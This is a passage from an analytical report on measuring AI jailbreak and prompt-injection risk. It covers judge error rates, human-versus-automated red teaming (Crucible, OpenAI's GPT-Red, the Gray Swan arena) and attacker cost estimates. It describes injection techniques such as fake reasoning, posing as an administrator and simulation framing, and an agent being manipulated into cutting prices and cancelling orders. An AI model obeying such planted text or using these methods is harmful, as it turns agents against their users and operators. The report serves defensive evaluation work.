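Judges that divide up the decision also did better in Mu's comparison, which tested six judges on two collections of human-labelled replies and used the same general language model for the five that needed one. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES and the first collection come from the same paper, so its result on the second is more convincing. HarmBench's classifier was nearly as accurate, with 88.3% agreement on the first collection.

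Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when few attacks succeed. The second collection contains 330 replies, of which 73 are successes, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time. A judge using the JailbreakBench instructions was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

### How errors change the reported rate

A judge can miss a real success, which is a false negative, or flag a failed attack, which is a false positive. The rate that a tool reports combines the two:

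observed rate = true rate × (1 - false-negative rate) + (1 - true rate) × false-positive rate.

The judge in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* had a false-negative rate of 23.6% and a false-positive rate of 2.3% on 600 human-labelled replies. With those error rates, a true rate of 1% would appear as about 3.0% (0.01 × 0.764 + 0.99 × 0.023).

| True success rate | Observed rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
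|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | None |
| 1% | 3.0% | 25% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 64% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 79% |
| 50% | 39% | 97% |
| 90% | 69% | More than 99% |

This judge overstates attack success rates when the true rate is below about 9% and understates them when it is higher. When nearly all attacks fail, even a small false-positive rate produces more false successes than real ones. Success rates for the most robust models therefore most need checking by hand, and these models also have the fewest reported successes to read.

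A tester who knows the error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate - false-positive rate) / (1 - false-negative rate - false-positive rate).

The correction works only if the error rates apply to the replies being judged. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks about biology and 11.4% of those about computer crime, so its overall miss rate would be wrong for both. Sometimes the observed rate shows that an error rate measured elsewhere doesn't apply. In Franco's study, a panel of five judge models flagged only 0.04% of almost 47,000 scripted attempts on Claude Fable 5 as successful. With a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the panel would have flagged more than 1,000 attempts even if none had worked. It flagged about 20, so its real false-positive rate must have been far lower. Requiring four of the five judges to agree probably lowered it, but may also have made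 the panel miss more successes.

When a tool reports success per goal instead of per attempt, each further attempt adds another chance for a false positive. With a false-positive rate of 2.3% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false success is 11% after five failed attempts and 50% after 30. Errors on the same goal are probably not independent, since a judge that misclassifies one reply may misclassify similar ones. Even so, a high success rate per goal after hundreds of attempts needs more checking than the same rate after one.

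### Which comparisons survive

If a judge makes the same errors on two targets, the one with the higher true rate will also have the higher observed rate, as long as the judge's false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 100%. The size of the difference is less reliable. With FAR.AI's error rates, true rates of 1% and 2% produce observed rates of 3.0% and 3.8%, so a model that fails twice as often looks only a quarter worse. True rates of 10% and 50% produce observed rates of 9.7% and 39%, which is still an obvious gap.

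Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on every model is a strong assumption, because models refuse and comply in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, for an observed success rate of 46%. On the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for an observed rate of 60%. Someone who saw only the observed rates would choose the first system, even though both are equally vulnerable.

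Larger gaps can disappear too. With the same error rates, the second system would show an observed rate of 30% even if no attack on it worked, and the first would show the same rate if about 23% of attacks worked. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because that figure is calculated on a mixture of replies rather than separately for each target.

A difference of 40 points between two models, from the same judge and the same number of attempts, is good evidence unless the judge's errors differ greatly between the two models. A difference of a few points usually isn't, and neither is a ranking that combines results from several papers. Nguyen and colleagues found that translation into less common languages ranked first of eight attacks when responses were judged by a list of refusal phrases, and last when they were judged by a rubric. They also reversed the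 order of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. A method that rewrites the request first led the science-fiction method 64% to 32%, then trailed it 16% to 66%.

For a close comparison, the tester can label a random sample of replies from each target and estimate the judge's errors for each one. The sample has to include replies that the judge marked as failed attacks, because checking only the reported successes will reveal false positives but not the successful attacks that the judge missed.

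### What a clean scan means

If all 840 replies in a garak test pass, the attacks may still have some chance of success, even if the judge is perfect. For n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, the chance that none succeeds is (1 - p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Passing all 840 attempts is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to roughly 0.36%, at which an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 200 attempts.

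The real limit is probably higher, because replies to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together. If the 840 replies came from 168 prompts, at garak's default of five each, and all five replies to each prompt had the same result, the limit would be 3/168, or 1.8%. It would be higher still if the judge missed some successes.

This calculation also applies only to attacks like the ones in the scan. Because developers patch widely known prompts, FAR.AI adapted published techniques instead of copying their exact wording. The number of prompts in a collection is a poor measure of their variety. In the 2024 comparison, 72% of garak's prompts belonged to one group, about continuing biased text, and PyRIT's conversational attacks totaled 20 prompts. An adaptive search can succeed where fixed prompts almost never do, as in Franco's study.

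Even a large and varied collection is a small sample of the possible attacks. FAR.AI's 67 techniques can combine into more than 100 million prompt designs, and it tried 1,000 at random and 500 that an expert had chosen. None was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But by the same rule as before, with none found in the 1,000 random designs, up to 0.3% of all the designs, or some 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to the target, and it doesn't treat a pass as proof of security.

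A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because one harmful reply, once a person has confirmed it, proves that the fault exists. This is the main reason to keep running scanners with old attacks, which can find returning faults with little effort. The tester can send the same prompts to the old and new releases, score all the replies with the same version of the judge, and read only the replies whose verdict has changed.

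Some evidence suggests that newer releases can be worse on familiar attacks. FAR.AI's expert-designed prompts included ten universal jailbreaks about biological threats for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas they included about as many for the newer model or more, and the random search found more against Grok 4.5 overall. A company that assumed the upgrade was safer in every area would have been wrong, though these results don't show that a repaired fault had returned.

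Repeated scans lose much of their value if developers train the model on the scanner's prompts. The model may then pass the scan but still fail when an attacker changes the wording. Testers can check for this by keeping some prompts out of the training data and comparing the model's results on those with its results on the prompts used in training.

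## People against programs: who finds more attacks

Crucible is a free website where the security company Dreadnode posts puzzles that involve attacking AI systems. In a typical puzzle, a chatbot has instructions not to reveal a secret string, and the player has to extract it. Players can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which Dreadnode supplies sample code. The site's logs therefore show people and programs attacking the same targets.

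*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days from February 2024. It treated each user's work on one challenge as a single case. Users automated at least part of the work in 347 of about 6,600 cases (5.2%). They solved 69.5% of the automated cases and 47.6% of the others.

People who succeeded by hand were quicker, with a median time of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used automation. The paper says they were 5.2 times faster, although these medians are nearly eight times apart. Both times run from a user's first message to the successful one, including breaks but not any time spent writing a program beforehand.

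Two sessions show how programs and people attack differently. In one, a chatbot could search a film database but had to keep one table secret. A program sent 614 variations on a query, and the last one, which misspelled the table's name, got the chatbot to reveal the table's contents. In the other session, a person needed 12 messages to get a chatbot's secret, and finally succeeded by disguising the request as a riddle.

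### How the study identified automation

Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who was using a program. They divided the logs into 19,823 sessions, ending a session when a user paused for more than five minutes. In the obvious cases, they counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They labelled another 159 sessions themselves and trained a classifier to extend the labels. The classifier relied mostly on the number of messages, the variety of internet addresses they came from and the regularity of their timing. Finally, two language models reviewed the sessions that the classifier flagged as suspicious, and the researchers counted a session as automated if either model labelled it that way.

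The result was 868 automated sessions, but the two models often disagreed. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881, which is more than the supposed combined total. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably counted some methodical people as programs. That error would make automation look more successful than it was, because people who try many variations are more likely to succeed than people who send a few messages and leave.

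### Skill, persistence and volume

Users chose whether to automate, so the 22-percentage-point gap may partly reflect differences between the users. Those who automated had to know how to program and care enough to do it. The manual group includes everyone who tried a few messages out of curiosity, and 41.1% of all users never solved a challenge.

Automated sessions also contained far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. Across the whole study, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, eight attempts would have solved a challenge 15% of the time, and 472 would have solved it almost always. The actual gap in success rates between manual and automated sessions was much narrower, so a typical manual attempt was probably much more likely to succeed than a typical automated one, and programs compensated by making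 more attempts.

Automation wasn't concentrated on easy challenges. If the automated cases had succeeded at the manual rate for each challenge, users would have solved roughly 48% of them, based on a rough calculation from the published rates, which is almost exactly the overall manual rate. Excluding two challenges that nobody solved entirely by hand, the gap between the automated and manual success rates, adjusted for challenge in this way, falls to about 17 points.

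The automated cases include 187 in which the user worked partly by hand. Users solved 63.1% of these, compared with 76.9% of the 160 purely automated cases, so moving the mixed cases to the manual group would widen the gap. Mulla and colleagues still recommend a mixture, with people devising the attacks and programs carrying them out. The success rates don't show that this is good advice, but it may be, since many users may have turned to a program only after failing by hand.

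The table shows seven of the 30 challenges.

| Challenge | Task | Users | Solved by hand | Solved with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | Extract protected information from a chatbot's instructions | 492 | 84% | 95% |
| whatistheflag2 | Extract a secret string | 287 | 71% | 94% |
| puppeteer3 | Make a chatbot produce a particular phrase | 336 | 52% | 72% |
| extractor | Extract protected knowledge | 831 | 33% | 27% |
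| brig1 | Make an agent run system commands | 311 | 4% | 6% |
| librarian | Reach protected contents of a database | 82 | 41% | 25% |
| popcorn | Reach a secret table in a database | 26 | 0% | 50% |

The last two challenges, librarian and popcorn, involved much the same task but had opposite results. Only about four people automated their attacks on librarian, and about four worked on popcorn purely by hand. Groups this small are weak support for the paper's view that programs are best at systematic exploration and people at creative reasoning. Automation's general advantage is better supported, because it had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

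Dreadnode sells tools for automated attacks and benefits from this conclusion, though most of the evidence for these doubts comes from its own paper. The targets were also weak by current standards, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Mixtral. The study is good evidence that persistent users with programs beat the average user in 2024, but it can't show how much the programs themselves contributed.

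### Models that attack without a person

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses the Crucible success rates to argue for handing red teaming to AI agents. But on Crucible, people chose when and how to use the programs. Another Dreadnode study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), tested models working alone. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human player and could write and run its own programs for up to 100 steps. Most models had ten tries at each of 70 challenges, some of which involved kinds of AI other than language models.

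The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Leading models did well at prompt injection, succeeding 49% of the time on average. They did much worse at breaking into the systems around a model and at model inversion, which means reconstructing a model's private data from its outputs. Even the best performers succeeded less than 26% of the time on those challenges.

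Dawson and colleagues also report that models were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard challenges, finishing in minutes what took people hours or days. If the human times included breaks, as they did in the study by Mulla and colleagues, those breaks could account for much of the difference. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably solve more.

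### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI explained in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) how it had trained its attacker model of the same name. It started with GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The researchers call this the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against each other. In each round, the training program gave a defender a task, such as dealing with a user's email, and gave GPT-Red a harmful goal and a piece of text it could change. GPT-Red typically saw the user's latest message and the original text. It wrote an attack, tried it on the defender and revised the attack based on the result. These trial attacks didn't count towards the reward. When GPT-Red submitted its final version, automated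 checks rejected any attack that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.

The defender then continues its task with the planted text present. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. Training adjusts both models after each round, so the defender learns to resist attacks that worked earlier and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

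In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, much as Perez and colleagues' attacker model had in 2022. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks developed against one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each.

GPT-Red's first attacks were crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later ones imitated the target's written reasoning, so that the target treated the planted text as its own reasoning. People were also using this kind of attack, which OpenAI presents as novel. Contestants in the prompt-injection arena run by Dziemian and colleagues tried it in almost 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that the organisers identified.

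### What 84% against 13% means

OpenAI's main comparison between GPT-Red and people came from the same arena. For three weeks in late 2025, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was about to read an email, a file or a web page, and the contestant controlled part of the text. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide that anything had gone wrong. Contestants could watch how the agent responded and revise the attack before asking for a verdict. Overall, 3.2% of their attempts succeeded.

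OpenAI recreated the arena internally and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The 13% can hardly be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, because people must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. Dziemian and colleagues' collection of successful attacks from the contest includes 109 against GPT-5.1, and it has no more than nine for each combination of model and scenario.

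Wallace and colleagues describe the result as an average attack success rate, so the 13% is probably the share of individual human attacks that worked, or an average of such shares across scenarios. If OpenAI used all 2,679 attacks in the collection, contestants had found most of them while attacking other models, but GPT-Red's 84% came from attacks it refined against GPT-5.1 itself. The comparison shows that GPT-Red's finished attacks worked far more often than the average human attack. Its lead over the whole group of contestants must be smaller, and the published figures don't show how large it is.

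People and programs also made different kinds of effort. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the last part of the contest, so contestants had little time with it, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each. At that pace, some may have used scripts or chatbots to help write their attacks.

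GPT-Red had practised on a range of OpenAI models, though not on the arena's scenarios. Wallace and colleagues say that it can make only a limited number of queries to the target, but they give no figure for this comparison. It could also receive richer feedback than a person, because its testing tool can return scores from AI judges and the probability that the target assigned to each token, as well as the target's actions. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack came close. GCG gets this kind of information from a model's weights, but an outsider attacking a commercial product often can't get it.

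OpenAI's other results help separate the effect of GPT-Red's special training from the effect of testing attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which lacked that training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could test attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Some of the advantage over people therefore comes from letting a capable model experiment, which any company with access to such a model could do.

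Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

### The vending machine and GPT-5.6

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to get the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the real agent. To get the price cut, it sent a message containing false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

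A person might well have thought of posing as an administrator, as contestants in the arena did in more than 111,000 attempts. No person attacked the vending machine for comparison, so the test is better evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system than that GPT-Red is more inventive than people.

A comparison with GPT-5.5 on another task shows the effect of GPT-Red's training more clearly. Both models tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-Red's training. They could choose which scenarios to attack and use what they learned in one scenario in later ones. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

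OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. After that training, OpenAI reports, only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections work on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the recreated arena, less than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeed. Fake reasoning, which had worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time, now works about 4% of the time in one of OpenAI's tests.

But GPT-5.6 had learned from this attacker, and it did less well on material that OpenAI had kept out of the training, including the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and the whole subject of agentic coding. Depending on the test, it resisted between just over half and 89% of those attacks. When OpenAI reran the human attacks from the 2025 arena, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success turned out to be a grading mistake. But people had written those attacks for earlier models and had no chance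 to adapt them, so the rerun is weak evidence of how a skilled person would do against GPT-5.6 today.

### A contest that people won

The best evidence in favour of human attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared human contestants with a search program in 29 scenarios, where both planted text to mislead an agent. The targets included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, with various defences.

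The program worked somewhat like TAP, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker model, and could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The best contestant used as few as 50 queries.

This comparison favours people as strongly as OpenAI's favours GPT-Red. A scenario counted as solved by people if anyone solved it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the program had only one run. If a second run had independently had the same 69% chance in each scenario, the two runs together would have solved about 90% of the scenarios. The true gain would probably be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues also expect more runs to help the program.

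Three people attempted all 29 scenarios, which allows a fairer comparison. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. The comparison is still imperfect because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results suggest that in 2025 a good search program was roughly as successful as a dedicated contestant, and that a large crowd was better than either.

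Nasr and colleagues and OpenAI can therefore both be right. Nasr and colleagues compared a single run of a program with the best of a crowd of people, while OpenAI compared a program's refined attacks with what was probably an average of human ones. GPT-Red is also a much stronger attacker than the 2025 program. Neither study gave skilled people and a program equal time, queries and feedback on the same new target.

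### Where each has the advantage

Programs have the clearest advantage when the goal is fixed, a computer can check for success and each attempt takes few resources. In the popcorn session on Crucible, for example, few people would have continued after 613 failures. A trained attacker such as GPT-Red makes attempts that are good as well as numerous, which the scripts of 2024 mostly did not. In the comparison where GPT-Red won most clearly, the organisers had already chosen the agent, the place for the planted text and the harmful action.

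People did that preparation in all these studies. None of the studies tested whether people or programs are better at noticing that an airline's chatbot can issue refunds, or at deciding that an unauthorised refund would matter. A company testing a new product has to answer such questions before any program can start. People can also direct a program's search, as FAR.AI's expert did by choosing which prompt designs to test. GPT-Red has had less training in long conversations, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks, so its prompt injection results may not carry over to those areas.

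A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee variety, whether people or programs produce them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of automated attacks may be one attack repeated thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their program's successes. People repeat themselves too. In the arena, one contestant produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks that presented the situation as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but they may reveal only one fault for a developer to fix.

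Large contests for human attackers have continued. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents in a month, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. In October 2026, Gray Swan, the company behind the 2025 arena, relaunched its contests with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That is more than seven times the arena's prize money, so human attacks are still in demand even though models can now write their own.

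Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that, in a recent contest on the training platform Hack The Box, teams using AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more. The challenges involved breaking into ordinary computer systems, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on language models.

Programs have still improved relative to people since 2024. On Crucible, automation mainly let users make more attempts against weak models. By 2025, a search program could match a dedicated contestant in many scenarios, and by mid-2026 GPT-Red could write much better prompt injections than the average contestant. A company that wants to test every new release against a known threat now has good reason to use a program first. People remain most useful for choosing the threats, checking the successes and looking for attacks that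 nobody has yet turned into a test.

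## What an attack costs in money, queries and computing time

An attack that rarely works can still be cheap if each attempt costs very little. The simplest measure of cost divides what an attacker spends by how often the attack succeeds:

cost per success = average spending per goal / success rate.

If an attacker spends an average of $2 per goal, including failed ones, and reaches 10% of the goals, each success costs $20.

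The same formula applies to queries, with the average number per goal divided by the success rate. In the comparison by Mehrotra and colleagues, TAP needed about 194 queries per success against Claude 3 Opus and PAIR needed about 229, even though TAP sent more queries per goal. TAP averaged 116.2 queries per goal and reached 60% of the goals, while PAIR averaged 55.0 and reached only 24%.

The fixed templates and encodings in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* worked about once in 590 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and once in 2,500 on Claude Fable 5. At an assumed price of two cents per attempt, a success would cost about $12 on Opus 4.8 and $50 on Fable 5. These prices are for a success on any goal, and an attacker who wants one particular answer may never get it with these methods.

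Developers can use the formula to measure how much a defence increases the resources an attacker needs. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to look for signs of manipulation across the whole conversation before each reply. They then ran seven conversational attacks on the trained and original models and compared the number of turns, attempts or rounds of search (depending on the attack) needed per success. The training multiplied that number by 3.1 for the least affected attack and by 122 for the most affected.

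That top figure is uncertain because it is based on only two successes. The attack's success rate fell from 86.7% of 120 goals to 1.7%, or two goals. That drop explains a factor of about 51, and the rest came from the extra effort the attacker spent per goal. With one more success and the same effort, the multiplier would have been about 81. Estimates of cost per success are generally least certain for the best-defended models, because attacks on them succeed least often.

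### Finding an attack and reusing it

Finding an attack is a fixed cost, and each use adds a smaller one. If an attack costs F to find and m to use, the average cost over n uses is

F / n + m.

If an attack costs $200 to find and five cents per use, an attacker who uses it once spends $200.05, but one who uses it a thousand times spends 25 cents per use. Universal jailbreaks are valuable because the attacker can spread the cost of finding one over many requests, instead of bearing it all for a single request.

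OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's cost rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. This is true if a single failure ends the task. An attacker with a 95% chance of success per turn would get through 100 turns without a failure only 0.6% of the time. If the attacker can retry failed turns, the cost rises only in proportion to the number of turns, and 100 turns at $20 each would cost $2,000. OpenAI suspends suspicious accounts, which makes retrying harder and moves the cost closer to exponential growth.

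Patches also raise an attack's average cost per use by limiting the number of uses. If the developer blocks the $200 attack after ten uses, each use has cost about $20.

### FAR.AI's price estimates

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, has the most detailed estimates of F for current models. FAR.AI imagined a budget-conscious attacker with a large pool of ready-made combinations of jailbreak techniques. The attacker picks a combination at random and tries it on eight harmful requests in one area of misuse. If it fails on more than half, the attacker discards it. Otherwise, the attacker tests it on more requests, up to 103 in total, and stops searching once a combination works on at least 75% of them.

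FAR.AI chose 103 requests to limit both false positives and false negatives. A candidate with a true success rate of 75% has at most a 5% chance of being judged better than that, while one with a true rate of 85% has an 80% chance of being judged better than 75%.

The estimate is roughly

cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for near-duplicates. The price per attempt comes from the number of tokens used and the developer's price for them. The number of candidates tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool. Because the attacker reuses the eight screening results, the average number of attempts per candidate is

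8 + 95s,

where s is the share of candidates that survive the screening. Suppose an attempt costs ten cents, one candidate in 20 would pass both tests, and 10% survive the screening. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 20 candidates, at a total cost of $35.

The correction raises the estimated cost of an attack when the successful candidates resemble one another. FAR.AI reasons that ten versions of one idea leave a model less exposed than ten unrelated ideas, which is fair, since one repair might stop all ten versions. But an attacker who picks candidates at random needs the same number of tries on average in both cases, so the corrected figure overestimates that attacker's spending when the successful candidates are similar.

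The table gives the estimates for the two models on which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks. The columns without screening are for an attacker who runs all 103 test requests on every candidate.

| Area of misuse | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
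| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Computer crime | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in all five areas.

FAR.AI also published simpler average costs per universal jailbreak: $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It divided its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, 63 and 18 respectively, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. These averages are less useful for estimating an attacker's costs, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak in one area.

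Even the more careful figures give the price of getting a convincing answer, which may not be correct. FAR.AI's judges checked whether replies were specific, relevant and detailed, but nobody tested whether the instructions would work.

### What "over $14,200" means

The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this kind of search. FAR.AI found none for either model, so its formula would have required dividing by zero. It instead assumed that the pool contained the equivalent of about three successes, the most consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. The true average could be far higher, or the pool might contain no universal jailbreaks.

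FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had found no universal jailbreak for these models "below an estimated $14,000", which readers could easily take to mean that one is available for a little more.

The bound depends partly on how many candidates FAR.AI tried. If it had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the bound for the same models would have been about $142,000. The bound also can't rank the models that share it. Grok 4.5 gets the same figure for biological threats as Claude Fable 5, although the true costs of attacking them may be very different. FAR.AI got the "over a hundredfold" difference it reports between models by comparing this bound with the measured prices, so the real gap may be much larger.

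An attacker could also find a universal jailbreak for less by searching differently. FAR.AI did not run adaptive attacks because they were too expensive at this scale, but it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. An attacker who wants to break only one model doesn't have to pay for a survey of that size.

### What tooling and expertise save

Screening saves money because most candidates are poor and a few attempts are enough to identify them. For Grok 4.5 and chemical threats, it cuts the estimated cost sevenfold, from $719 to $102. In the other areas where *AI Security Leaderboard* reports any finds, it cuts the estimated cost by between nearly fivefold and nearly elevenfold.

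Even very crude screening provides most of the savings. FAR.AI recalculated the costs with different settings and took the median of the five areas for each model. For Grok 4.5, the median cost was $925 without screening, $129 when the attacker screened each candidate with one attempt, and $164 with the standard eight attempts. With 30 attempts it rose to $323, because the screening itself had become expensive.

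FAR.AI saved money in the same way. Testing all 1,500 of its candidates on all 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Its first screening stage took 240,000, and only the combinations that did well went on to further tests.

Much of the remaining cost comes from measuring precisely how often a jailbreak works. When FAR.AI varied how precisely the attacker had to measure this success rate, the final test ranged from 21 to 441 requests, and the total cost rose roughly in proportion. A company that wants to compare two models needs to show that a jailbreak works on 75% of requests, but a criminal who wants three answers does not.

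Expertise saved more than screening did. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 candidates from the same techniques, and 385 of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 63 of 1,000 candidates selected at random. An attacker would expect to try about 16 random candidates to find a universal jailbreak, but only one or two of the expert's. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 231 of the expert's 500 candidates succeeded and 18 of the random 1,000 did, so an attacker would expect to try about two of the expert's candidates or 56 random ones.

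The expert had not tailored the candidates to any particular model. The candidates mostly reused a few techniques that had worked before, so the 385 successes represent far fewer separate ideas. They also did best where random search had done best, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and didn't discover new ones.

These prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the expert's time and the work of collecting and adapting 67 techniques, writing 360 harmful requests with marking criteria, and having specialists review half of those requests. An attacker who had to build all this would spend far more than $102, while one who copied a working jailbreak from a forum might spend nothing. For attackers without its tools, FAR.AI treats the figures as a relative comparison. The ranking is more robust than the dollar amounts, since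 Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every setting FAR.AI tried.

### What it costs to let an agent search

AutoRISE finds new attacks without an expert by having a coding agent rewrite its own attack program. Gautam and colleagues spent $115.85 on two runs lasting about 15.4 hours in total. The run against four moderately protected models cost $41.07 and produced 579 successful prompts, at about seven cents each. The run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini cost $74.78 and produced 258, at about 29 cents each.

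For comparison, most of the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's chatbot in 2022 earned $1.50 to $1.90 per attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The comparison is rough because the targets and standards of success differed, and because many of AutoRISE's prompts are variations on a few techniques. In the run against the stronger models, two techniques accounted for 97% of the successes.

In the run against the moderately protected models, successes accumulated steadily from the start, and the first $5 was enough to cover all eight categories of harm. In the run against the stronger models, the agent explored for a long time before it found techniques that worked, so the first $5 produced few successes.

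Once the prompts existed, testing them on another model cost $1 to $3. For the first collection of 200 prompts, that is one to four cents per successful attack on an average new model, and 17 to 50 cents on GPT-5.2, where nearly all of the prompts failed.

Gautam and colleagues estimate that AutoRISE costs about a hundredth as much as methods that train an attacker model, which can take hundreds to thousands of hours on specialised chips. That saving seems too large for most of the range. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 hours would cost $2,000, about 17 times as much as AutoRISE.

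The three judge models, which read every prompt and reply, accounted for between 54% and 72% of AutoRISE's cost. Attackers with a single goal could avoid most of this expense by reading the replies themselves, but a developer who wants a reliable success rate has to judge the failures too.

Earlier figures from AIRTBench, the 2025 test of models working alone, show that cost can depend heavily on the attacker model. Dawson and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost an average of $6.70 per run, or about $14.30 per success. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 13 cents per run and succeeded in 16.9% of runs, which works out to about 77 cents per success.

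The cheaper model was better value for the challenges it could solve, but it solved only 27, while Claude solved 43. An attacker could try the cheaper model first and pay for Claude only when it failed.

Failed runs were much more expensive than successful ones, using an average of 49,200 tokens compared with 8,600. The most expensive successful run cost $6.06, while one failed run cost $133.35. Part of the difference arose because Dawson and colleagues told the models to continue until they solved the challenge or reached 100 steps. As with FAR.AI's screening, an attacker can save most of the money by abandoning hopeless attempts early. The dollar figures are out of date because the models and their prices have changed.

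### Putting a price on detection

None of these calculations includes the risk of getting caught. If each message to a commercial service had an independent 1% chance of getting the account blocked, an attacker who needed 350 messages would lose three or four accounts on average.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a success rate that takes repeated messages into account. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

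1 - 0.2(K / N)²,

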